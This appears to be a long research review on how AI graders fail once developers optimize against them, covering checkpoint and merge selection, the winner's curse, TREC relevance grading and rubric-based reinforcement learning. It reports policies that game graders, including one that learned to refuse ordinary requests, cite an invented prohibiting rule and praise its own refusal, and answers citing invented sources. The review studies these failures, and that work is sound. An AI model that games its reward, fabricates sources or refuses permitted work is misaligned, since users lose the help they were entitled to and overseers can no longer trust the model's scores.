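Best-of-*n* picks one answer at a time, but developers can also use a grader's average score to pick a training checkpoint, a system prompt or a recipe for merging models. The released system is then the one the grader scored highest, so the grader has become an optimization target even though no model was trained on its scores.

Averaging scores over a few hundred questions cancels most of the grader's random errors, but not errors linked to a pattern that recurs across a candidate system's answers.

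Suppose the developer in the running example compares two prompts for the same model. Prompt B tells the model to cite a source for every claim. As a result, just under a quarter of its bad answers cite a convincing but invented source, which the grader always accepts.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 60% | 55% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 30% |
| Grader accepts | 58% | 63% |

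Prompt B wins by five points, and it would still win if the developer tested both prompts on a million questions.

An agreement study can catch such a habit if its sample includes outputs from the selected candidates. *InfoMem* (2026), a method for training models to work with long texts, picks its checkpoints by validation accuracy. A human annotator then labeled outputs from the untrained model, a baseline trained by reinforcement learning and the final system, and agreed with the study's model grader 99.5% of the time. The task was fairly easy because both had the correct answers, but the sample covered systems from before and after training.

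### Merging as a search

Merging works best on models that developers fine-tuned from the same base model. Such models stay close together in parameter space, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. If the training loss changes smoothly, an equal mix of two models has a loss above their average by at most an amount proportional to the squared distance between them. Many recipes work with the changes that fine-tuning made to each parent:

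merged parameters = base parameters + sum over parents of [coefficient × (parent's parameters − base parameters)]

Finding good coefficients takes trial and error, which an evolutionary algorithm can automate. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. Their three parents, all descended from Mistral 7B, were one Japanese model and two English models specialized in mathematics. Each parent had two settings, a mixing coefficient and the share of its changes to keep, so a recipe consisted of six numbers. The search repeated four steps:

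1. The algorithm draws a small batch of recipes at random around its current best guess.
2. A program builds a merged model from each recipe and has it answer 1,069 problems.
3. Each model's score, or "fitness", is the share of problems it solves correctly in Japanese.
4. The algorithm moves its guess towards the recipes that scored best and adjusts how widely it draws the next batch.

After 1,000 trials, the researchers kept the recipe with the highest score. The search required grading more than a million answers, far more than people could have rated. The recipe's coefficients added up to nearly 2, so it amplified the parents' changes instead of averaging them. On 250 separate problems, the merged model scored 52.0%, compared with 30.0% for the best parent and 35.2% for the same merging method with standard settings. It also solved some problems that none of the three parents had solved,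 so an agreement study on the parents' outputs would have contained no correct answers to those problems.

This search used an almost exact check. A program compared the last number in each answer with the correct one, and a language detector checked that the text was Japanese. An answer with faulty reasoning but the right number would pass, but the check left little else to exploit. Open-ended text has no such check, so a search on this scale would need a model grader.

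*Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) takes that step, but it evolves written solutions instead of models. One language model breaks the user's request into requirements, and another, the grader, scores each solution against them. The half of the solutions with the highest average scores become parents of the next generation. The grader's comments also guide the revisions, so its errors can affect both what the solutions contain and which ones survive.

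### The winner's curse

The highest of many scores tends to be too high, even with an exact check. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the best score will be about 3.2 standard errors above the candidates' true quality. For pass/fail items, where *p* is the pass rate,

standard error = √[*p* × (1 − *p*) / number of items]

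With 200 items and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so the top-scoring system appears about 11 points better than it is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

| Equally good candidates | 50 items | 200 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| 100 | 18 points | 9 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 23 points | 11 points | 5 points |

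Candidates usually answer the same items, which reduces the inflation. An unusually easy set of items raises every score and gives no candidate an advantage. Closely related models also tend to fail on the same items. If any two candidates' results on an item have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.8 would reduce the 11 points to about 5.

Candidates usually differ in true quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. The real share is the variance of true quality divided by the total variance of the scores. If true pass rates have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the same as the noise, half of the lead is real. The developer was right to pick the winner but should expect it to score lower in future. As a search narrows to similar recipes, the real share falls because true quality varies less while the noise stays the same. *Reinforced Model Merging*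 (2025), which scores merges on small samples to save time, describes this pattern. The small samples were good enough to guide the early search but could mislead it later.

The real share may also be low when the parents have no clearly distinct skills. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested six merging methods on models with overlapping or conflicting training in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. Only the oldest and simplest method, which adds up the parents' changes as in the formula above, reliably improved performance. A long search among merges that barely differ from the base model will mostly select merges that scored well by chance.

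In the search by Akiba and colleagues, luck would have added about 5 points to the winner's score on the 1,069 search problems if all candidates had been equally good and independent. That luck can't explain the 52.0% score on the test, because the search didn't use those 250 problems to choose the recipe. Rearranging layers from two models then raised the test score to 55.2%. That is only eight more correct answers, and the researchers report the best of several pairings, so this smaller gain could well be luck.

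Scoring every item in a 1,000-trial search would take over a month on a single consumer graphics card, so there is strong pressure to use fewer items. *MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) uses about 2% of the items, which cuts the computation needed for scoring by a factor of 50. With some 20 items, the raw score of the best of 1,000 equally good candidates would be about 35 points too high. *MERGE³* therefore combines the raw score with a prediction, based on the parents' abilities, of the merged model's performance on the remaining items. The resulting model did much better than its parents on Japanese mathematics, but not as well as the model from the full search.

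One of their theorems is too optimistic because it doesn't account for the winner's curse. It states that if each candidate's estimate has an average error of at most ε, the best estimated score will on average be within ε of the best true score. With 1,000 equally good candidates and independent normal errors, the gap would be about four times ε.

Testing the winner once on fresh items removes the inflation, but the inflation returns if the developer uses those items to choose again. Fresh items don't correct the grader's errors. Prompt B would still score about 63% on new questions, and the developer would need human ratings of both prompts' answers to discover that prompt A is better.

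### Merging by a model grader's score

No published experiment appears to have merged models by a model grader's score and then had people check the selected model. The nearest case is *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model. Separate teams trained expert models, which Cohere merged by weighted averaging. Cohere adjusted the weights by hand and by trying small changes around the current best mix, and used about 500 metrics to inform the final model. The published benchmarks include both exact checks and comparisons by a language model.

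Cohere followed merging with a "polishing" stage, which included more training on human preferences, rather than assume that people would like a model that had merged well. The stage was partly meant to repair faults that merging had introduced. A model grader then scored the finished model above DeepSeek V3 in all 23 languages tested, and human raters preferred it in eight of nine. These results broadly agree, but the model had changed a great deal since the merge, so they provide little evidence about the merging search.

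Even without a direct test, we can infer that a search over six numbers has far fewer ways to find a grader's blind spots than training that adjusts billions of parameters. But the search can still exploit them if the candidates differ in how often they write bad answers that the grader accepts. If one parent often invents sources, giving it more weight may raise the score and lower the quality, as prompt B did. The risk is realistic, because some systems at WMT25 that had used metrics in training or reranking did better on automatic scores than with human raters. How often merging alone causes such a gap is unknown.

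### Averaging graders and policies

Merging can also protect against a grader's errors. In early 2024, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed WARM, which averages the parameters of several reward models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Errors peculiar to one model should partly cancel, as they do when several graders' scores are combined, but the averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single one. Later that year, the same group proposed WARP, which trains several policies on a reward, averages them, and moves the result part of the way back towards the starting model. The last step keeps the outputs closer to those on which the reward model is likely to be accurate.

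Later results support the first idea more clearly than the second. *Merge and Guide* (2025) merged value models, which estimate the reward that a partly written answer will lead to. On most of the reported tasks, one merged model guided writing about as well as the separate models did together. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) built a new grader by merging a text reward model with a model that handles images, using 400 examples to choose the merge settings. Cohere tried WARP's method of combining policies, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, and found no significant gain over plain averaging. However, Cohere's expert models had different specialities, while WARP merges policies trained on the same reward.

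Averaging can't cancel errors that all the models share, and reward models built from the same base model and trained on the same ratings probably share many. The averaged model is also a new grader, so agreement studies of its components are only indirect evidence about it.

### Search systems that contain their grader

Research on search engines provides the human ratings that the work on merging lacks. At the annual Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), teams submit "runs", which are ranked lists of passages for a set of queries. Human assessors judge the relevance of the passages, and runs that put relevant passages near the top score well. *UMBRELA* (2024) introduced an open-source tool of the same name that uses GPT-4o to rate relevance from 0 to 3.

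In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) argue that this tool can replace the assessors. They compared the two on 77 runs from 19 teams at TREC 2024, using recent queries that had no relevance judgments yet. The human and automatic rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, and adding human help to the automatic labels didn't raise it. The tool was more lenient than the assessors. On average, it judged 108 of 332 passages per query irrelevant, while the assessors judged 172 irrelevant.

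A grader can be wrong about many passages and still rank systems well if its errors affect all systems alike. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that on five earlier TREC collections, UMBRELA had kappas of only 0.42 to 0.50 with the assessors, but its system rankings had taus of 0.85 to 0.95 on one standard measure.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, accept the 0.89 correlation but not the conclusion drawn from it. Including both weak and strong systems raises the correlation, and among the top 20 systems, where researchers look for progress, tau was only 0.51. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, since the assessors had fully judged only 27 queries.

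One team built a similar grader into its system to try to exploit the automatic evaluation. It pooled documents from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o judge them. The resulting run came fifth in the automatic ranking and 28th in the human one.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team using UMBRELA to rerank its results. They reordered each run by UMBRELA's labels and scored it with both those labels and the human ones.

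| Systems compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, reranked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

The low tau values among the top systems call for some caution. Five systems form only ten pairs, so a tau of −0.40 means the rankings agreed on three pairs and disagreed on seven. Reranking every run with the same labels also made the runs more alike, which lowers tau even if the grader is no worse. The inflated scores are stronger evidence. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels, which suggests nearly perfect search, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

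The same reranking consistently improved the runs according to human judgments. Another team entry, which reranked a baseline with a language model, rose from ninth to fourth in the human ranking. Reranking with UMBRELA therefore improved search but made UMBRELA much less useful for measuring the size of the improvement.

Meng and colleagues found the same circularity with eight rerankers, models that reorder search results. They used each one to judge the rankings produced by all eight and by a simple keyword search. The judges rated their own rankings highest, followed by those of related models. This is almost inevitable, because a reranker places at the top the documents it would later label relevant.

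Sharing a model with the answer's writer can also affect a grader's judgments when the grader played no part in producing the answer. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), three judges assessed the same answers, which were written from retrieved documents that sometimes contained a planted false claim. On answers that had avoided the claim, the judge running on the writer's model flagged problems 4.3 percentage points less often than the other two. Some of the other judges' extra flags may have been false alarms, so the more lenient judge wasn't necessarily less accurate.

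### Systems that know how the grader works

A system can benefit when its builders know the grading method, even if it doesn't contain the grader. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built Crucible, a system that writes reports with citations. An automatic grader checked each report for "nuggets" (questions and answers that human assessors had written down as important) and checked whether the cited documents supported the text. Crucible and the grader used the same Llama model.

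In one version, the researchers used the grader's prompt to discard sentences with unsupported citations, which raised the automatic citation score by 18% to 20%. In another, they gave Crucible the assessors' nuggets, and it covered 44% to 59% more of them. Using both the prompt and the nuggets brought scores to between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure.

The researchers don't regard these scores as real achievements, but their human check consisted of reading only two reports on one topic. They disagreed about which had more relevant facts, although one of them found the citations in the optimized report more trustworthy. Results from TREC 2025 are more informative. Citation filtering raised the automatic citation support score from 0.83 to 0.99, and the filtered versions all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. On a different TREC task, human ratings of citation support for the team's methods ranged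 from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks aren't directly comparable, but the automatic scores seem to have stopped distinguishing methods that people could still tell apart.

### Agreement that expires

In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), Dietz generalizes these findings. Researchers show that a grader agrees with people on current systems, most of which don't use it. Developers then find that the grader improves their systems, and more of them build it in. Later systems therefore differ from those in the agreement study by using the grader, which makes its scores unreliable. The scores increasingly reflect access to the grader, and worse systems may win. Dietz calls this a "co-adaptation spiral" and concludes that reported correlations with human judgments go out of date, so each round of evaluation needs new human judgments.

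Other safeguards, such as using several graders or varying the prompt, offer limited protection because developers can build them into their systems too. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of the argument, adds that graders from different model families still share training data. Hidden reference labels seem a stronger defence than Dietz allows, and *Insider Knowledge* itself recommends blind evaluation. Even so, a system may guess what is hidden. Crucible generated one of the assessors' questions about a court award against Bayer without access to their list.

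Dietz also argues that human judgment, unlike a grader, can't become a reusable component. This is only partly true, because developers can train a model on past human ratings and build it into a system, though they can't do this with ratings people haven't given yet.

The experiments show that adopting a grader weakens it as a measure, but not that developers have ended up with worse search engines. A ranker can only reorder existing documents, so it has less scope to exploit a grader than a model that writes new text. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) trained rankers on labels that language models had produced in several ways. The labels that agreed best with people generally produced the best rankers, so in this case an agreement study was a good guide to how well the labels would work for training.

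Apple used a grader to improve App Store search and measured the gain without it. In *Scaling Search Relevance*, Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on human judgments of search results and used it to label millions more for training the store's ranker. On separate human judgments, the new ranker's score for the top result rose only from 0.867 to 0.868. In a worldwide test on live traffic, the share of searches that led to a download rose by a statistically significant 0.24%, and it rose in 89% of the national stores.

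## Training a model on a grader's scores

Reinforcement learning changes the whole model after every round of grading, whereas best-of-*n* leaves the model unchanged and a merging search adjusts only a few numbers. It also uses the grader far more than an agreement study does. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which examines models trained on rubric scores, the grader scored 512 answers per step for 300 steps in a typical run, or 153,600 in all.

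### One training step

Much of this training uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each step has four parts:

1. The policy writes several answers, often eight, to each prompt in a batch.
2. The grader scores every answer.
3. The algorithm converts each score into an "advantage", which shows how the answer compares with the others in its group.
4. It adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely, with a limit on how much one step can change.

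The advantage is a normalized score:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose the grader in the running example accepts five of eight answers to a prompt. Four of the five are good, and the other cites an invented source. The average score is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so every accepted answer has an advantage of 0.77 and every rejected one has −1.29. The algorithm therefore reinforces the answer with the invented source as strongly as each of the four good ones.

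The algorithm compares answers only within a group, so a grader that scores every answer one point too low does no harm. But as with best-of-*n*, a grader that can only tell easy prompts from hard ones is useless, even if its overall correlation with human raters is high.

If the grader accepts all eight answers, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If it accepts seven, the rejected answer has an advantage of −2.65. Late in training, when the grader accepts nearly everything, each of its few rejections therefore carries a large penalty, and some of the rejected answers are good. Blind-spot answers never receive this penalty, so training still pushes the policy towards them.

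### A large grader in place of people

To find out whether rising scores mean better answers, a developer needs ratings of the policy's answers throughout training. Human ratings are expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This reference model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of the results, then trained policies against the smaller models. They could score any policy with both the small model and the reference model at little cost.

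As training went on, the small model's score kept rising, while the reference score rose and then fell. The paper calls this overoptimization. A simple formula fitted the reference score in reinforcement learning, except very early in training:

reference score = *d* × (α − β × log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of an output's new probability divided by its old one. The constants α and β depend on the small reward model, and larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline came later. According to the formula, the score peaks when *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and by the time *d* is about 2.7 times that value, the policy has lost everything it gained. Penalizing KL divergence had much the same effect as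 stopping training early, and didn't raise the peak.

Later researchers used the same design with language models as references. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, grades policies with both the training grader and a stronger model from another family, but warns that the stronger model isn't ground truth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges the same limitation. The design can show that a policy has exploited the training grader, but not whether the reference labels match what people want.

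### How often new credit is undeserved

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as a panel of references. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that the training grader marked as met. In each field, they trained the model once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

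A rising score could reflect better answers, more grader errors, or both. To separate them, the researchers looked at what the policy had just learned to do. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training grader now marked as met but hadn't at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three references reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

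| | GPT-4o-mini, medicine | GPT-4o-mini, science | GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | GPT-OSS-120B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| False positives as a share of all verdicts | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate during training | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% | 15% to 21% | 19% to 28% |

Most of the new credit that the weak grader gave late in training was undeserved by the panel's standard. With the strong grader, the rate of undeserved credit was much lower and showed no upward trend. The researchers repeated the weak-grader medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

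The table gives false positives as a share of all verdicts, which understates the usual false-positive rate, the share of unmet criteria that a grader accepts. Before training, the panel credited the model with about 25% of the rubric's weight in medicine and 30% in science, so the weak grader was accepting roughly 14% of unmet criteria in medicine and 28% in science.

The level of the exploitation rate is harder to interpret than its trend. A policy's answers would vary between checks even if it had stopped learning, so the grader would credit some new criteria by chance. If the grader is inaccurate, much of that credit will be wrong. The rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer, but that alone wouldn't explain why the weak grader's score kept rising while the panel's levelled off.

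Even the policies that exploited the weak grader scored higher with the panel than the original model did. With training against the weak grader, the panel's score for medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell only to 0.36 by step 450. In science it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. A developer who trusted the weak grader would have overestimated these gains and trained for too long.

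The medical benchmark HealthBench gave similar results. On 1,000 of its questions, the original model scored 0.214. Training with the weak grader raised the score to 0.293 at step 200, before it fell to 0.277. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. The paper says the weak-grader run lost 25% of its gain, but these figures give about 20%. HealthBench's criteria come from physicians, but GPT-4.1 applied them, and the researchers ran each combination of policy, grader and field only once. The small decline at the end is therefore weaker evidence than the large difference between the two graders.

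### The errors that training multiplied

GPT-5.4 described why the training grader had been wrong in each of 53,447 cases of undeserved credit, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, it might give full credit for naming several items when the criterion required an explanation of each.
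- In 34.6%, it credited something that the answer had only implied, or a claim without the reason or qualification that the criterion required.
- In 29.4%, it matched too loosely, accepting a related concept or the right general topic in place of a specific claim.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both graders, in both fields and throughout training. In these runs, the policy apparently learned to elicit more of the kinds of error the grader was already making, rather than discovering new ones. A developer could therefore plausibly foresee some exploitation by examining a grader's errors before training, as *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to do.

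### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Calculating the exploitation rate takes three frontier models and a large number of verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper check, the self-internalization gap, that uses no grader. The policy first writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The researchers then measure how probable the policy finds those same answers with and without the rubric in its prompt:

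gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

Both averages are per token. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric as with it. When the original model could see the rubric, the panel gave its medical answers 0.75, twice the highest score that any checkpoint of the weak-grader run reached without the rubric.

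In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two measures that both rise for most of a run will correlate highly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The weak grader's score peaked at or near the end of training, too late to show when to stop. In the medical runs with the weak grader, stopping at the gap's peak would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below its own peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training grader's peak.

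The check measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric is good. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept improving to the end, but by then the same three frontier models, judging without the rubric, preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's.

### A rubric that leaves things out

Mahmoud and colleagues found this second failure by asking the panel to compare the final trained model with the original, both with and without the rubrics. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. A more accurate grader can't fix this problem, because the results disagree even when the same models make both comparisons.

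Without the rubrics, the panel also rated the answers on several qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training had nearly tripled the length of the answers, which the rubrics' weighting helps explain. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about correctness or things to avoid carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. A rubric writer can easily list facts that a good answer should include, but can't list every false or irrelevant statement it should leave out.

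The panel's instructions may account for part of the reversal. Even without a rubric, the panel was asked about conciseness and told to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but a panel with other instructions might have penalized the extra length less. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench questions, where the panel without rubrics preferred the original model in about 57% of cases with a majority winner.

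A more accurate grader still helped. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality, made without rubrics, fell by 2.26 points during medical training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the medical result with three training runs and physician-written criteria. Training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 26.6 to 32.1 on rubrics like those used in training. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the separate physician criteria for whether an answer suits the user's situation. Told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long answer.

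The paper argues that missing criteria are only part of the explanation and that adding up points also contributes. When every criterion earns points separately, a policy can make up for a wrong decision about urgent care by adding easy, unrequested advice. The researchers tested this by keeping the wording of the criteria but giving credit only when a whole group of them was met. This recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria, so the scoring rule caused at least part of that loss.

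DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied the physicians' criteria in these tests. On HealthBench's own comparison with physicians, its balanced F1 score (a measure similar to macro-F1) was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on the criteria for complex responses, with 0.45 against the physicians' 0.57. The scores it gives long, elaborate answers may therefore be less reliable than the overall figure suggests.

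The choice of reference can reverse the conclusion about whether training improved the model. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna to compare science answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answer in 99% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answer in 90%.

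### When the reference is fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B as their reference grader. The same model was the strong training grader in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and Liu, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores. Some of these graders gave a score directly, and others reasoned in writing first. Most of the reasoning graders had learned to reason by imitating the reference grader's reasoning.

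Fine-tuning brought the graders close to the reference. On 738 items, the 14-billion-parameter model's agreement with the reference (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.42 to 0.88. The researchers then used the graders to train three small language models for up to 1,200 steps. Nearly all the resulting policies eventually scored close to the maximum with their training grader, but their scores from the reference varied greatly.

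| Training grader | Alpha with the reference | Reference's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct scoring with rubrics | 0.897 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference | 0.893 | High |
| 14B, direct scoring | 0.878 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 0.860 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference | 0.859 | High |
| 4B, reasoning learned without copying | 0.851 | Low |

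Agreement before training predicted these results poorly. The grader with the highest alpha produced policies that the reference scored badly, and two graders with alphas of 0.859 and 0.860 had opposite results. The test items came from the same kind of data as the graders' training examples, and none came from the policies later trained against the graders. Larger direct-scoring graders allowed a higher peak and delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it.

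The policies trained with the copied-reasoning graders eventually earned high scores from the reference, but at least one did so by exploiting it. The reference's scores for these policies rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. The researchers read more than 100 answers from one policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule that prohibited them, and added text praising its own refusal. The reference gave these answers high scores even though its prompt already included an instruction to mark down answers designed to win a high score. Several further changes to the prompt didn't help.

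The same policy did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In creative writing, the 8-billion-parameter policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and not far below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the hard prompts, mostly programming and mathematics, it scored 39.1%. Another policy, trained with a grader that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. Among other methods, it added requirements that the user had never set and that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

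The creative-writing result undermines the reference grader as well as the training grader. Comparing their scores is informative only if a high reference score means a good answer, but the reference score rose fastest as the policy learned to refuse. The Arena-Hard win rate shows that a different model, with different prompts and a different grading method, made a similar mistake. The reference model and the Arena-Hard judge aren't fully independent, since OpenAI made both. A developer who saw only the scores would have thought this was the most successful training in the study.

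Copying the reference's reasoning may have caused this outcome. A grader that reasons like the reference is likely to share its blind spots, so a policy that learns to fool the grader will fool the reference too. If the grader's blind spots were different, the reference could still recognize the policy's answers as bad. This explanation implies that copying the reasoning hid the exploitation from the reference without preventing it, but the experiment doesn't test that directly.

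Liu and colleagues used no human ratings for their central comparison. Their own inspection is enough to reject the high scores of the policy that refused to write an essay, because refusing is clearly unhelpful. But it doesn't show how much the other policies improved before exploitation began, or whether people would have ranked the graders in the same order. The reference's low scores are probably more trustworthy than its high ones, because exploitation pushes scores up.

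### Three parts of the gap

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Reward hacking then means that average bias grows during training. The experiments above suggest splitting this growing gap between the training grader's scores and people's scores into three differences, which add up to the full gap if all the scores use the same scale.

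| Difference in scores | What makes it grow | What a developer needs to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Training grader with the rubric, minus reference with the rubric | Grader error | A stronger grader |
| Reference with the rubric, minus reference without it | An incomplete rubric, or a poor rule for combining its criteria | The same stronger grader, used both ways |
| Reference without the rubric, minus people | A reference that is itself fooled | Human ratings of the trained model's outputs |

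These differences call for different responses. A better training grader would have helped in the weak-grader runs, where grader error was large. In the strong-grader medical run, most of the problem was in the rubric. For the Llama policy that learned to refuse requests, the training grader and the reference agreed almost perfectly by the end, and nearly all of the error came from disagreement between the reference and people. Close agreement with a reference therefore shows that a grader is accurate only if the reference is still accurate on the new outputs.

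Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 was 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, reached 80.2 and 80.1, and the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong grader therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did. When it gave credit that the panel rejected, the panel may sometimes have been wrong, so some of the 15% to 28% exploitation reported under the strong grader may not be exploitation.

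These comparisons also used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. They show that the panel can apply a rubric to ordinary answers. But neither the reference panel nor the training grader has been shown to stay accurate on the long answers of a policy trained to satisfy a grader.

### Training that improved the answers

Exact checks and human ratings show that training on a grader's scores can produce real gains. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that models trained on rubric scores also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions that can be scored without a model grader. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same for ordinary rubric training, with accuracy rising from 41.1% to 44.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 42.9% to 49.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.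 On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.6% and the larger model's barely changed.

Writing was the clearest success in that study. Both rubric-free judges preferred the trained model in at least 98% of decided pairs, and its appropriateness score rose by 16 points. However, this evidence comes from model graders. The researchers don't know why writing improved while medical advice got worse. They suggest that the writing model may have worked new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

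A few studies include human ratings. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trained a system to write research reports and tested it on three benchmarks whose graders were not used in training. It also compared the system with another trained system in a blinded human evaluation of 30 pairs of reports, with three evaluators per pair. The paper treats the human evaluation only as a check on the direction of the automatic results.

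The best evidence from human evaluation comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. A frozen copy of the original model graded the plans, using rubrics that were taken from published papers and hidden from the model being trained. Plans had grown longer and longer in early experiments, so the researchers penalized any plan over 750 words.

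Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and rated its plans 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the original's. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the original's twice.

The experts judged the trained model's plans sounder and more likely to lead to good results, but preferred them only 43.7% of the time for clarity and 36.4% for feasibility. There was a sign of this during training, when Claude Sonnet 4, used as an independent grader, rated the plans as increasingly inefficient in cost and effort. The training grader rated them as improving on that point too.

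The researchers might not have tried this method if they had first run an agreement study. A jury of three frontier models, all stronger than the training grader, had a kappa of only 0.297 with the experts' consensus. But training on a noisy grader's scores can still improve a model if the grader's errors mostly cancel out over thousands of goals and training ends before the policy learns to exploit the remaining errors.

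Stopping early probably mattered as well. After about step 120, the training grader's overall score kept rising while Claude's diverged from it, and the plans included more superfluous detail. The researchers therefore kept the model from step 100. The experts rated only that version, so their preference for it isn't evidence about the later versions, which the training grader scored higher.

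## Whether agreement before training predicts exploitation

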